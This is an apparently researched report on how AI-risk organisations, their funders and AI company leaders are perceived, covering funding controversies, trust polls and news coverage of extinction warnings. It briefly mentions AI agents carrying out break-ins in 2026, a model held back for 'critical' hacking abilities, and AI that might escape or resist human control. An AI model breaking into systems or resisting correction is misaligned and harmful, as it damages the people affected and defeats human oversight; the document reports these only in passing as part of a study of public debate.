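People can only give money to an organisation, or apply to work there, if they know which one it is. But the largest sums have not depended on fame. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, published in October 2023, lists grants from Open Philanthropy, including $5.2 million to the Center for AI Safety and $97 million to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. An institute with a funder like this needs a good reputation among the few people who decide on such grants, and it can find researchers if it is known at a few universities.

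Invitations to testify seem to work the same way. In September 2023 Jeff Alstott of the RAND Corporation, a large policy research institute, and Dewey Murdick of CSET told a Senate subcommittee about the long-term risks of AI. Senator Mitt Romney said afterwards that testimony from Alstott and others "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". Committee staff probably choose witnesses from institutions they already know, so an organisation can benefit from being known in Washington even if most voters don't recognise its name.

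A name also makes a claim easier to check. If an institute predicts that AI will escape human control within five years, readers can ask what the prediction is based on and check in five years whether it was right, which they cannot do if it is attributed only to "experts". Public scrutiny is also harder when a proposal and its attribution are kept private. In April 2023 Alstott emailed members of a network of policy groups a proposal for licensing AI developers, and asked them to keep the document and its attribution off the public internet. He said he had already shared it with about 40 congressional staff. RAND later said he had asked for privacy because the proposal was not final, but it could already influence legislators' staff while the public had no chance to criticise it.

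### Issue ownership

Political scientists' theory of issue ownership describes what a party gains when voters connect it with an issue. John Petrocik, who introduced the term, described ownership as a reputation that a party earns by paying attention to a problem for years, until voters believe the party is more committed than its rivals to solving it. On this basis, The Monkey Cage's *Issue ownership* (2009) advises parties to talk about the issues they own and avoid those their opponents own.

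Belgium's Green parties are a clear example of organisations whose name is tied to a concern. Walgrave, Lefevere and Tresch (2012), in *The Associative Dimension of Issue Ownership*, used a survey in which 908 voters in Flanders said, around the 2009 elections, which party, if any, came to mind for each of ten issues. For the environment, 87 per cent named the Greens. On each of the other nine issues, no more than 50 per cent named the same party.

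Voters can associate a party with an issue without thinking it the best party to handle it. In a larger online panel of Flemish voters, 95 per cent associated the environment with the Greens, but only 59 per cent rated them the most suitable party to deal with it, alone or tied with another. The association seemed to help a party only among voters who considered the issue important. Even among those voters, it raised the chance of voting for the party by no more than a few percentage points on average.

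For a research group, the equivalent of a vote might be a donation, an application or an invitation to give evidence. If the theory applies to research groups too, an institute that owns the issue of AI risk would gain little from the general public while so few voters treat AI as a priority, and more if that changed. The comparison is loose because a donor can support several institutes or none, while a voter usually has to choose one party.

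An organisation may also struggle to win ownership of an issue among people who dislike it. Walgrave, Lefevere and Tresch report in *The limits of issue ownership dynamics* that a party's supporters update their beliefs about it most readily, while its opponents are unaffected. A campaign group that advertises its record on AI risk might therefore mostly impress people who already like it.

### FTX and the reputation of effective altruism

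Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a jury convicted him of fraud a year later. He had promoted effective altruism, and his foundation had funded work on AI risk. When a donor is this closely tied to a movement, people may think worse of the movement for what the donor did.

The Pulse survey of early 2025 has some evidence that people who have heard of FTX rate effective altruism lower than people who have not. Jamie E and Moss counted only respondents who passed a test of knowing what effective altruism was. On the stringent test, those who had heard of FTX gave it 4.4, while those who had not gave it 5.6. On the more permissive test, the ratings were 4.5 and 5.5. Chance alone would rarely produce differences this large, but the groups were small, since only about 56 people in the sample would have passed the stringent test.

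This does not show that FTX lowered anybody's opinion. As Jamie E told a reader who asked about the result, some people may have heard of effective altruism only through the scandal, so they had no earlier, better opinion of it. The test makes this more likely, because the researchers counted a reference to a scandal or a controversial figure as evidence that someone knew of the movement. People who follow financial news may also have already been more sceptical of wealthy philanthropists. To measure any damage, researchers would need ratings from the same people before and after the collapse.

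Few people knew of the movement, which probably limited any damage among the general public. Many more Americans had heard of Bankman-Fried than could explain effective altruism, so most people who knew about the fraud didn't know enough about the movement to connect the two. Among those who could explain effective altruism, 65 to 70 per cent still had a positive view of it and 20 to 28 per cent had a negative one.

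Journalists and officials did make the connection. A Politico article about Open Philanthropy, which was funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, introduced effective altruism as "a movement made famous by disgraced FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried". Open Philanthropy had not run FTX, but readers encountered it alongside the scandal because both it and Bankman-Fried were associated with effective altruism.

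### When the funding becomes the story

Politico focused mainly on the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that pays the salaries of fellows with technology expertise in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows. Fellows worked for several of the senators most active on AI legislation, and one had come straight from OpenAI.

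Open Philanthropy also had close ties to companies that Congress was considering how to regulate. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, an Open Philanthropy employee sat on Anthropic's board, and Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, was married to Anthropic's president. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the fellowships a conflict of interest. The AI researcher Deborah Raji worried that talk of extinction would distract Congress from bias, misinformation and privacy, and that a licensing system would protect the biggest companies from competition.

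Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme did not pursue particular policies or screen applicants for belief in long-term risks. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, denied that its funders or grantees were motivated by money. He argued that rules for the most advanced models would burden OpenAI and Anthropic more than smaller firms. Moskovitz promised to put any returns from Anthropic back into philanthropy. Zwetsloot and Levine pointed out that other bodies, including the American Association for the Advancement of Science, also fund congressional fellows.

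These replies answer some of the charges better than others. Moskovitz's promise addresses the suspicion that he wanted to get richer, but not the possibility that he favoured a company he believed in. The comparison with other fellowships shows that the arrangement was normal, but a scientific association does not usually have such close ties to one AI company. Zwetsloot's statement about screening is also somewhat at odds with a 2022 Open Philanthropy document, which said the fellowship would consider people who shared the funder's interest in catastrophic risks, though it also said candidates did not need to hold any particular worldview.

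The critics' claim that the network was working for Anthropic also had a weakness. While Alstott was promoting licences for advanced AI, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark publicly opposed them because they looked like "picking winners".

The accusation became simpler as other outlets repeated it. Fortune (2023) wrote four days later that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence across Washington". TYT (2023), a left-wing news programme, stressed the billionaires behind the group, while the conservative Daily Caller News Foundation called it "left-wing". Both sides could use the story because it was about who paid for the advice, which could anger readers who had no view on whether AI is dangerous.

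Horizon had to go on defending itself. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, online by November 2025, repeats Stretton's 2023 accusation and Horizon's old reply. But the dispute does not seem to have put off every donor. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* recommends the organisation to philanthropists and says that every fellow who completed the programme stayed in policy or public service. Founders Pledge is asking people to give, so it has reason to present Horizon well.

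Campaign groups faced similar questions from an AI company in 2025. OpenAI, which was defending itself against a lawsuit from Elon Musk, subpoenaed several non-profits that had criticised it, including Encode. It said it wanted to know who was funding them and whether Musk was involved. Encode denied that he had funded it. A small organisation has to find lawyers to answer a demand like this even if it has nothing to hide.

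Critics can ask the same questions of the other side. Birnbaum (2026), in *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm them*, reports that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the billionaires who put tens of millions of dollars into the 2026 midterms to elect AI-friendly candidates. But a hidden interest would harm a research group more than a company, because people expect a company to defend its own interests, while a research group asks people to believe it because it has none.

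### "Doomers"

Critics often call people who warn of extinction "doomers". In September 2023 a Politico headline described "Silicon Valley doomers" shaping the British prime minister's plans for AI. Futurism reported that in January 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, called the backlash against AI "extremely hurtful" and blamed "doomers" for spreading a negative "narrative". Nvidia is the largest maker of AI chips and earns more when people build more AI, so Huang has a financial stake in the debate.

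The word describes someone's temperament, so a speaker can use it to dismiss a claim without saying what is wrong with it, and a research group can only respond by denying that it is gloomy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, was just as scornful when he told Politico that the concern was "speculative science fiction", but he also asked what the claims were based on and how likely they were to come true. A research group can try to answer those questions.

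A label like this could do more damage if the public connected the concern with a single organisation. In the Belgian data, voters' opinions of how well a party would handle an issue closely followed their opinions of its ideas in general (the correlation was 0.68, where 1 is a perfect match). If people judge an institute in the same way, an opponent who makes it unpopular also makes its warnings less believable. It's harder to discredit a concern this way when Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and the American Federation of Teachers share it.

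Nobody seems to have measured how much the word "doomer" changes what people believe about AI. Huang complained that the doomers' message had worked, which suggests he did not think the label had stopped it.

### Are the companies' warnings a form of marketing?

AI companies face a different suspicion, that they warn about their products to sell them. Saying that a product could end the world implies that it is powerful, which may impress investors. Rules aimed at future catastrophes may also leave today's products unregulated, or require licences that new competitors cannot afford. And a company that warns of the danger can present itself as the right one to handle it. Venkatasubramanian summed up what lawmakers were hearing from companies and organisations close to Open Philanthropy as "You should be scared out of your mind, and only I can help you."

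Critics on the right have made similar arguments. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to get regulation that would suit it. Blaze Media's *AI’s PR is in the toilet* quotes estimates of catastrophe from Musk, Hinton and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, and compares the situation to Russian roulette in which the people who loaded the gun ask for trust.

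The timing of some warnings counts against the charge that they are only advertising. Altman's first warning came before OpenAI existed, Hinton's came after he left Google, and Jacob Coxon's came after he left Anthropic without any shares. People with nothing to advertise would have little reason to repeat the warnings if that were their only purpose.

The warnings also seem to be poor advertising, at least to the public. Futurism argues that AI's image problem cannot be separated from industry leaders' talk of extinction. An NBC News poll found that 46 per cent of voters felt negative about AI and 26 per cent felt positive. But the companies raise most of their capital from investors, who may take "dangerously powerful" as a reason to invest.

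Actions that cost a company money are better evidence of its sincerity than its statements. TechSpot's *These are the tech CEOs young people trust most and least* (2026) notes that OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because of the model's "critical" hacking abilities. Delaying a release costs money, but saying that a model is too dangerous to release quickly also advertises its abilities.

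The argument that companies' warnings are marketing explains what the warnings leave out better than it explains why companies give them. Company leaders have warned of extinction but did not sign the 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence, which fits commercial self-interest. This does not show that they were lying about the danger, since a warning can be both true and profitable.

### How little people trust the companies' leaders

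Whatever the companies' motives, most Americans distrust their leaders. The figures vary a great deal with what pollsters mean by trust.

| When and who | What people were asked to trust | Share who did | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| November–December 2025, Americans aged 16 and over | AI companies, to make decisions about AI | 15% | Anthropic |
| August 2026, Americans aged 18 to 34 | Each of nine technology leaders, to act responsibly on AI | 19% to 35% | TechSpot |
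| September 2026, US adults | The leaders of AI companies | 24% (a lot or some) | Quinnipiac University |

For the largest of these surveys, Anthropic (2026) commissioned YouGov to question 51,993 people online. AI companies were the least trusted of the institutions it asked about. Twenty per cent of respondents trusted the federal government to make decisions about AI, and 43 per cent trusted independent experts. The result is more believable because it is unflattering to Anthropic's own industry. However, Anthropic also campaigns for government oversight, and the survey supports that position.

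The August poll, by CNBC and the research firm Generation Lab, covered 1,088 people, according to unwire.hk's *美國年輕人集體不信任 AI 巨頭 Alex Karp不信任率高達 81% 居首* (2026). Of those polled, 35 per cent trusted Microsoft's Satya Nadella, the highest share for any of the leaders. Altman had the trust of 31 per cent, Amodei 24 per cent, and Alex Karp, of the defence and data company Palantir, 19 per cent.

The reported shares for trust and distrust add up to 100 per cent for these leaders, so CNBC seems to have counted people who had never heard of a leader as trusting or distrusting him. In a January poll published by Tech Oversight (2026), which campaigns for stricter rules on technology companies, people had the option of giving no opinion of Altman, and 44 per cent took it. Of those with an opinion, 53 per cent viewed him unfavourably, compared with the 69 per cent of young people who distrusted him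 in the CNBC poll. The polls differed in their questions and respondents, but a "don't know" option would probably have reduced the distrust that CNBC found.

In March 2026 Quinnipiac University asked respondents whether the people and organisations leading AI development represented their interests. 5 per cent said yes, 47 per cent said no, and 46 per cent said they did not know enough to say.

A person can also trust a leader in one way and not in another. YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders of major AI companies?* (2026), a question from 13 November, was about character in general, while CNBC's was about acting responsibly and Anthropic's was about who should decide. Someone might believe Amodei when he says that AI is dangerous, and for that reason not want his company to decide what happens next.

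British opinion is similar. TechRadar's *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* reports that 59 per cent of Britons have an unfavourable view of AI companies, compared with 50 per cent for big technology companies in general. Daily AI users are the exception, with 41 per cent favourable and 34 per cent unfavourable.

#### Does warning about the risk make a company less trusted?

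Amodei has warned about AI more persistently than most chief executives, so comparing him with the others might show whether speaking out harms a leader's reputation. The polls give conflicting results. In August, young people trusted him less than Altman. But in May, registered voters disliked him less than Altman, according to Veleonis' *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026), a consultancy's poll of 1,566 people. Amodei's negative ratings exceeded his positive ones by 33 points, compared with 51 for Altman and 66 for Mark Zuckerberg of Meta.

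The same poll found that voters viewed Anthropic negatively, while Axios (2026) ranked it 15th for reputation among the 100 most visible US brands. Differences in how well people know these companies and their leaders could easily hide any effect of the warnings.

Common Dreams (2026) quotes Amodei as calling the public's negative view of AI "fundamentally a crisis of trust". He thinks people have distrusted companies, governments and the technology industry for decades, and that no publicity campaign will change their minds, though curing cancer might.

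### What distrust changes

Most Americans worry about the risk from AI despite widespread distrust of AI companies. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, took Politico's September poll as a sign that most people believe the industry leaders' warnings. In Quinnipiac's poll from the same month, 73 per cent of respondents were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, and 74 per cent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. These add up to 147 per cent, so at least 47 per cent must have been in both groups.

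The overlap does not show that they believed the leaders. They may have heard about the danger from scientists or the news, or they may worry because they distrust the people in charge. The technology journalist Russell Brandom expressed this distrust when Zuckerberg published an optimistic essay about AI, commenting that "the fact that Zuckerberg isn’t worried makes me more worried" (quoted in Common Dreams). An unpopular company might therefore raise concern whether it warned people or reassured them. Polls cannot separate these explanations, so experiments that vary the messenger are a better test.

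Public distrust of AI companies seems to do more harm to remedies that leave those companies in charge. When Veleonis asked voters which of eight large companies they trusted most to develop AI responsibly, 59 per cent chose none or were unsure, and the most popular company, Google, got 10 per cent. A company that warns of catastrophe and offers its own carefulness as the answer will probably convince few people.

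Outside regulation is popular even though some of the companies ask for it. In September, 86 per cent of Quinnipiac's respondents supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. By the same arithmetic as before, at least 60 per cent must have both supported the standards and distrusted the leaders. But Quinnipiac's question did not mention that any company wanted such standards. A pollster could test whether that matters by telling half the respondents that Anthropic supports the measure and naming no supporter to the rest.

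It's less clear whether distrust creates the demand for regulation. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 54 per cent of Democrats said that AI's leaders did not represent their interests, compared with 35 per cent of Republicans, and 88 per cent of Democrats said that the government was doing too little to regulate AI, compared with 59 per cent of Republicans. Distrust could explain the difference in support for regulation, but Democrats are usually more willing than Republicans to regulate business of any kind. In Anthropic's survey, people who used AI every day at work and at home trusted AI companies more than others did, yet 74 per cent of them wanted the government involved, compared with 71 per cent nationally.

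People do not trust the government much either. Veleonis found that 58 per cent of voters wanted more federal regulation of AI, but 83 per cent did not trust Congress to do it responsibly. In the CNBC poll, 40 per cent of young people wanted the federal government to make the rules and 36 per cent preferred an independent body of experts.

The preference for independent experts suggests that people who distrust the companies for their lack of independence might listen to research groups. It also makes disputes over their funding more serious, because a group that the public comes to see as part of the industry would lose this advantage. Much of the field has relied on Open Philanthropy, whose main funder invested in Anthropic. A research group would be safer with several unrelated donors and a published list of what each one gives.

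## How do news media select and frame the story?

The public learns about these organisations, their funders and their warnings largely from journalists, who have room for only a small part of what happens. Heavy coverage of an issue makes people think about it and treat it as important, an effect that communication researchers call agenda-setting. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw tested the idea in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, during the 1968 presidential campaign by asking 100 undecided voters which issues mattered most and comparing the answers with how much attention news outlets gave each issue. The two rankings matched almost perfectly, though the outlets may partly have been following what voters already cared about. The theory does not predict what people will conclude about an issue. Somebody who reads ten stories about AI and extinction may decide that the idea is silly, but will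 probably still think of it when a pollster asks what could end humanity.

The theory fits the summer of 2026, when break-ins by AI agents were in the news and more of the Existential Risk Observatory's respondents named AI unprompted in August than in the previous survey. It fits the year after April 2023 less well, because unprompted awareness had barely risen by April 2024 even though Geoffrey Hinton's resignation and the one-sentence statement on extinction had both made headlines in spring 2023. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a paper on how to mobilise the public, calls the statement the most successful attempt so far to win attention, but finds little strong evidence that such publicity increased the public's interest.

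One possible reason is that the coverage was wide but brief. On the day of the statement, CNN (2023) complained that news organisations had mostly treated it as "just another headline". Also, the Observatory's next survey did not come until eleven months later, so any effect could have faded by then.

The political scientist Lance Bennett proposed in 1990 that reporters keep roughly to the range of opinion among officials and other powerful people, a theory known as indexing. Outside critics get little space when those people agree, but the news covers more views when they disagree. After the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, for example, a reporter could attribute worry about an AI catastrophe to governments without endorsing it.

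Two weeks later OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, and the powerful people in the story were directors, executives and investors arguing over who should run the company. Wilson complains that the coverage became a corporate drama when it could have been about AI risk. He doesn't support this with a count of articles, and reporters had little to quote about safety because the board had accused Altman only of not being consistently candid.

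Indexing probably holds less strictly for AI than for a war or a budget. Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker (2025), in *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence*, point out that debates about AI mostly follow events rather than an election or parliamentary timetable, and that journalists have more say in such debates. In Swiss, German, British and American newspapers from the two years before ChatGPT, they found that companies and scientists were prominent speakers, but journalists supplied much of the context themselves.

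### Coverage before ChatGPT

Many computer scientists say that AI journalism focuses excessively on killer robots, while critics of the AI industry say that it gives companies free advertising. Before ChatGPT, counts of articles mostly supported the industry's critics.

*Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016) analysed thirty years of the *New York Times*. Discussion of AI increased sharply after 2009 and was more optimistic than pessimistic throughout. Worry about losing control of AI grew in the later years, but so did hopes for AI in healthcare and education.

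The Reuters Institute's *An Industry-Led Debate* examined eight months of British AI coverage in six mainstream outlets in 2018 and found that nearly 60 per cent of articles were about new products, announcements or initiatives from industry. The Oxford Internet Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* gives running shoes, sex robots and brain preservation as examples. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities, according to Nielsen's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*. Nielsen directed the Reuters Institute, so he was partly citing his own colleagues, but he also points to a review of 30 studies that found mostly positive coverage with an economic frame.

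American newspapers were more cautious by 2021. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) examines 208 articles that the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* published between July 2021 and June 2022. The articles gave more attention to AI's everyday uses and current effects than to speculation about its future. Their tone was more positive when the only people discussing an AI tool were its developers or sellers.

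### More danger after ChatGPT, but little extinction

For *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) collected 5,846 articles published on 18 popular English-language news sites from six months before ChatGPT's release to six months after. The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842, about a sixfold increase, although they describe it as tenfold in the abstract.

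The share of articles with language about danger rose from 37.7 to 44.8 per cent. Two people then read 400 of the sentences containing such language, half from each period. About a third of the earlier sentences presented AI as the source of the danger, compared with about two-thirds of the later ones. Much of the increase came from sentences about fraud, cheating and other misuse, but the share about broad or unspecified threats also rose, from about 15 to about 29 per cent.

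ChatGPT's release may not fully explain this change. The articles run to 31 May 2023, so the second period includes the pause letter, Hinton's resignation and the first day of coverage of the extinction statement. Ryazanov and colleagues do not claim that the release caused the change, and their method can't separate the effect of a new product from that of organised warnings about it.

Extinction remained a small part of the coverage. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) identified 16,312 English-language articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024, that reported harms or risks from AI. The table gives the share that mentioned each of six kinds of risk. An article could mention several.

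| Kind of risk | Examples | Share of articles |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | Lost jobs, political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related | Loss of privacy, discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive | Over-reliance, harm to mental health | 14.2% |
| Content safety | Abusive images, help with weapons | 8.3% |
| Existential | Human extinction, loss of control | 7.2% |
| Environmental | Use of energy and water | 1.9% |

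The researchers started with 42,853 articles that mentioned AI. About 1,180 of them, or fewer than 3 per cent, mentioned existential risk. Right-leaning outlets mentioned it in 9.1 per cent of their articles on AI harms, compared with 6.8 per cent for left-leaning outlets.

These figures are approximate. The researchers could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, partly because of paywalls. They used an OpenAI model to sort the harms into categories, and about 15 per cent of the 1,060 decisions they checked were plainly wrong. Such errors matter most for small categories, because a few mislabelled stories about job losses could noticeably inflate the figure for extinction. Counting articles also gives *Time*'s June 2023 cover, "The End of Humanity", the same weight as a paragraph on an inside page.

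Headlines from the same period seem more negative than full articles. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* cites an analysis of British headlines from early 2023 in which only 13 per cent concerned positive uses of AI.

North American outlets were less negative about AI than about other subjects. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) compared 8,924 articles about AI with 4,000 other articles from the same 12 outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East. In North America, 33 per cent of the AI articles were negative, compared with 41 per cent of the other articles. In the other three regions, 13 to 15 per cent of the AI articles were negative.

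Piper and Pearman also had two AI models draw a moral from each article. North American stories about AI were 15 percentage points more likely than those from elsewhere to carry a moral of caution, but the gap shrank to 5 points once the researchers adjusted for negative tone. They conclude that much of the caution reflects the generally negative tone of North American news. The adjustment may remove too much of the gap, since a story about a danger is negative partly because of its subject.

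Coverage can also discourage readers from acting, even when it isn't negative. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study of coverage in the *New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo* between June 2020 and September 2023. The researchers found less hype than they had been led to expect, but a recurring idea of "open-ended technological inevitability". A reader who thinks AI's progress is inevitable has little reason to write to a senator about it.

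Nobody appears to have published a count of the 2026 coverage. Piper and Pearman's paper came out that October, but the articles it covers end in September 2024. Any claim about how the break-ins or Jacob Coxon's resignation changed the news therefore rests on reading individual stories. A researcher could fill the gap by recording whom each article that mentions extinction quotes and whether it names a research group.

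### Who gets quoted

Barakat (2024), in *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, counted the people in *New York Times* articles on AI from January to March 2024. Of those quoted, 67 per cent worked in the commercial technology industry. Only 3.5 per cent of the people mentioned came from civil-society organisations, which would include most research and campaign groups. Reporters tended to call industry staff "experts", but described a Berkeley professor as an "outside expert" and cast other outsiders as sceptics. Barakat doesn't give the number of articles, and three months of one newspaper is a narrow sample.

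Indexing helps to explain why research groups are obscure. It predicts that a reporter with space for three quotations will choose the people with the most power over the outcome, who in AI are mostly company executives. An institute that has studied the danger for twenty years has no such power, so the reporter is less likely to quote it.

Even among academics, a few get most of the attention. Ryazanov and colleagues cite a study of British and American coverage in which the ten most-cited AI scholars took up 70 per cent of the media space. The reporters are a small group too. Ryazanov and colleagues also cite a study of 3,098 articles on AI from four outlets over 11 years, of which Cade Metz of the *New York Times* wrote more than 200. Metz also broke the news of Hinton's resignation. A press officer who knew a handful of such reporters could reach a large part of the English-language coverage.

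Powerful organisations can also set the terms of an interview by choosing when and where to meet a journalist and what to put on the agenda, according to *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making* (Horváthová, 2025), a master's dissertation on extinction in the British news. The dissertation is openly hostile to the idea of existential risk and sometimes careless. It attributes the Future of Life Institute to Nick Bostrom, apparently confusing it with his Future of Humanity Institute, so even someone researching the subject can mix up the names.

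### Robots, numbers, duels and personalities

Editors need a picture for a story about AI, but a misaligned program has no appearance, so some use a still from *The Terminator*. The picture suggests that the danger lies in a metal body and a hatred of people, but the usual argument that AI is dangerous requires neither. A reader who rightly thinks that walking robots are clumsy may then dismiss a warning about software.

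Headlines that give an expert's probability of doom often leave out which outcome the expert meant, by what date, and on what assumptions about regulation. Two experts who agree could therefore give different figures, such as 10 per cent for human extinction within a decade and 25 per cent for any AI catastrophe this century. A figure's meaning can also change when another outlet repeats it, as happened when HeadTopics retold Evan Hubinger's estimate.

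Journalists often present an issue as a debate between two opponents, which can mislead readers about how opinion is divided. In 2004 Maxwell and Jules Boykoff found that about half the articles on global warming in leading American newspapers had given roughly equal attention to human and natural causes, although climate scientists overwhelmingly blamed human activity. AI researchers have no comparable consensus about extinction, but they are not evenly divided between those who expect it and those who dismiss it. Wilson cites a survey of about 2,700 of them in which most gave at least a 5 per cent chance of human extinction or another catastrophe. Many of these researchers presumably think disaster unlikely but too likely to ignore, and a debate between two extremes omits their view.

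Opinions about AI also vary along more than one dimension. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) describes a study that proposed four narratives in AI news: existential risk, immediate social risks, a balance of risks, and "effective accelerationism", the belief that people should develop AI as fast as they can.

Profiles are easier to read than arguments, and reporters like rivalries. Barakat found that some *New York Times* stories cast the participants as heroes and villains, setting Anthropic against OpenAI or the United States against China. A reader can follow this kind of coverage for years without learning why anyone thinks an AI might resist correction.

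Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who wrote the Freethink article, is a fierce critic of the groups that warn of extinction. She also complains that reporters quote the warnings but rarely mention the effective altruism and rationality movements behind them, or donors such as Dustin Moskovitz, although Politico and outlets that followed it had already run headlines about his money. She wants every story about out-of-control AI to say who is giving the warning, which ideas shaped it and who pays for their work. A donor's name doesn't tell readers whether a warning is right, but her approach would also give them the name of the organisation behind it, which they now lack. If reporters followed her advice, research groups would become better known and more open to attack.

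### The journalists' side

Reporters can check whether a chatbot has given bad medical advice, but not whether a machine that nobody has built will escape control. Will Knight of *WIRED* told Weiss-Blatt that there was "no way of knowing a lot of this stuff", and recalled Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind saying much the same. When reporters cannot test a claim, they tend to rely on the standing of the person who makes it.

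The people who know most about the best AI models usually work for the companies that sell them, and most of the others belong to groups that campaign or raise money on the issue. A reporter who refused to quote anyone with an interest would have few sources left, so reporters usually quote people with different interests. Vicsek and colleagues found that articles were most positive when developers and vendors were the only sources, which suggests that quoting a mix of sources helps.

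Journalists also need an event to report. The claim that AI may become dangerous is as true one day as the next, so an organisation has to provide a letter, a report or a resignation, or wait for an accident. The July break-ins produced several days of news in one month, while twenty years of research produced few that an editor would consider newsworthy.

Journalists also defend their interest in bad news. Ryan Heath, then at Axios, told Weiss-Blatt that there was "no accountability in congratulating a company for achieving great AI". Bad news can also attract readers. A *Guardian* writer reported that an article on the worst outcomes from AI had drawn five times as many readers as its companion on the best. The headline of the more popular article had Eliezer Yudkowsky predicting that everyone might drop dead in the same second, and a comparison of two articles can't show what readers prefer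 in general. A large readership also doesn't show that a story changed minds, which researchers test in experiments such as *AI X-risk in the news*.

### Jan Kulveit in the Czech media

In April 2023 the Czech AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit described a year of talking in Czech about AI risk in mainstream newspapers, on public radio and national television, and on some of the most popular podcasts. He gave up the much larger English-speaking audience, but he thought Czech was a good language for experiments because a clumsy phrase was unlikely to spread beyond the country.

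Kulveit tried to explain the problem and answer questions instead of campaigning for a policy. He often explained a difficulty through a smaller version that people could already understand. When an interviewer asked why nobody could simply switch off a dangerous AI, he replied that in practice nobody could shut down the New York Stock Exchange either, because too many people would defend it. An AI embedded deeply enough in human affairs might be equally hard to remove.

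He also avoided describing a particular disaster, because listeners would think of a way to prevent it and conclude that they had solved the problem. He compared people facing a more intelligent machine to chimpanzees facing humans. A chimpanzee does not understand a tranquilliser dart and could not have listed it among the dangers beforehand. When an interviewer said they did not expect robots to start shooting, Kulveit agreed and talked about people gradually losing control of events.

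Kulveit tried to help the audience judge disagreements between experts by looking for the part of each argument that did not depend on technical knowledge. Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Meta, had argued that people already manage other intelligent beings by raising children and regulating corporations. Kulveit pointed out that anyone can judge whether those comparisons are reassuring without deciding which scientist is cleverer.

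Kulveit chose to talk about losing control of the future rather than the death of the listener's children. He believed that frightened people think less clearly, and that nobody could control the effects of the idea of doom once it had spread. He also suspected that talk of doom encourages companies to race, since both depend on the belief that AI will soon be immensely powerful. Elon Musk had helped found OpenAI partly because he worried about safety. One reader doubted this, arguing that alarm would draw far more people into safety work and regulation than into building AI.

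Kulveit thought the Czech debate was slightly more sensible and better informed than the English one, and that his approach was perhaps partly responsible. His account can't establish either point, because he didn't measure the coverage or the audience, and he quoted from interviews he was fairly happy with. He also turned down most requests, so he probably met the more serious journalists. He noticed that technical journalists had become better informed after ChatGPT, which would have improved the debate without him.

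The language of Kulveit's interviews gave him some protection, but that may not last. He offered English-speaking readers machine translations of some interviews, and a hostile reader could make them just as easily. Stories now also spread from English into other languages. Nikola Jurkovic's Thanksgiving letter reached Hindi readers within days.

### Paying for reporters

Some funders try to improve coverage by training journalists or paying their wages. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism teaches early-career reporters about AI and supports them while they work in newsrooms such as *Time*. Its funders have included Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute, which both want the public to take the danger seriously. The Pulitzer Center, an older American non-profit, also trains reporters and pays for investigations of AI, though these mostly cover harms that AI already causes, such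 as unfair decisions about welfare or policing.

Training addresses a weakness in coverage, because a reporter who understands how developers test models is less likely to use a picture of a robot and less dependent on a company's press office for an explanation. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist whom Weiss-Blatt quotes, blames competition for readers, which discourages newsrooms from paying for slow, careful work. A grant can pay for the time that work takes.

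The objection to grant-funded reporting is that the funder may influence the story. A reporter whose salary comes from people worried about extinction may hesitate to write that the worry is overblown, or to investigate the donors. A grant can also embarrass the newsroom later. In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried's family foundation awarded a grant for a reporting project to Future Perfect, the Vox section that covers subjects close to effective altruism. Vox put the project on hold when FTX, his cryptocurrency exchange, collapsed.

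Supporters reply that the host newsroom's editors decide what to publish, and that foundations have long paid for reporting on health and climate. They can add that news organisations already take money from the AI industry. OpenAI gave $5 million to the American Journalism Project, which supports local news, and has paid publishers including News Corp and the *Financial Times* to use their articles. The *New York Times* has a different interest because it has been suing OpenAI over copyright since 2023.

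A newsroom that keeps editorial control can answer the charge that a donor dictates its stories, but the donor can still change which subjects it covers. If a donor pays for a reporter to cover AI, the newsroom will run more stories about AI even if nobody tells the reporter what to write. Funders presumably want this, and readers may think it worthwhile if the subject was neglected. But readers can only judge if the newsroom names the funder beside each story, where they will see it, as well as on a page about its finances. Researchers could also remove the bylines from stories by funded reporters and their newsroom colleagues, and ask people on both sides of the debate to rate the stories for accuracy and fairness.

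## Which messages and messengers change minds in experiments?

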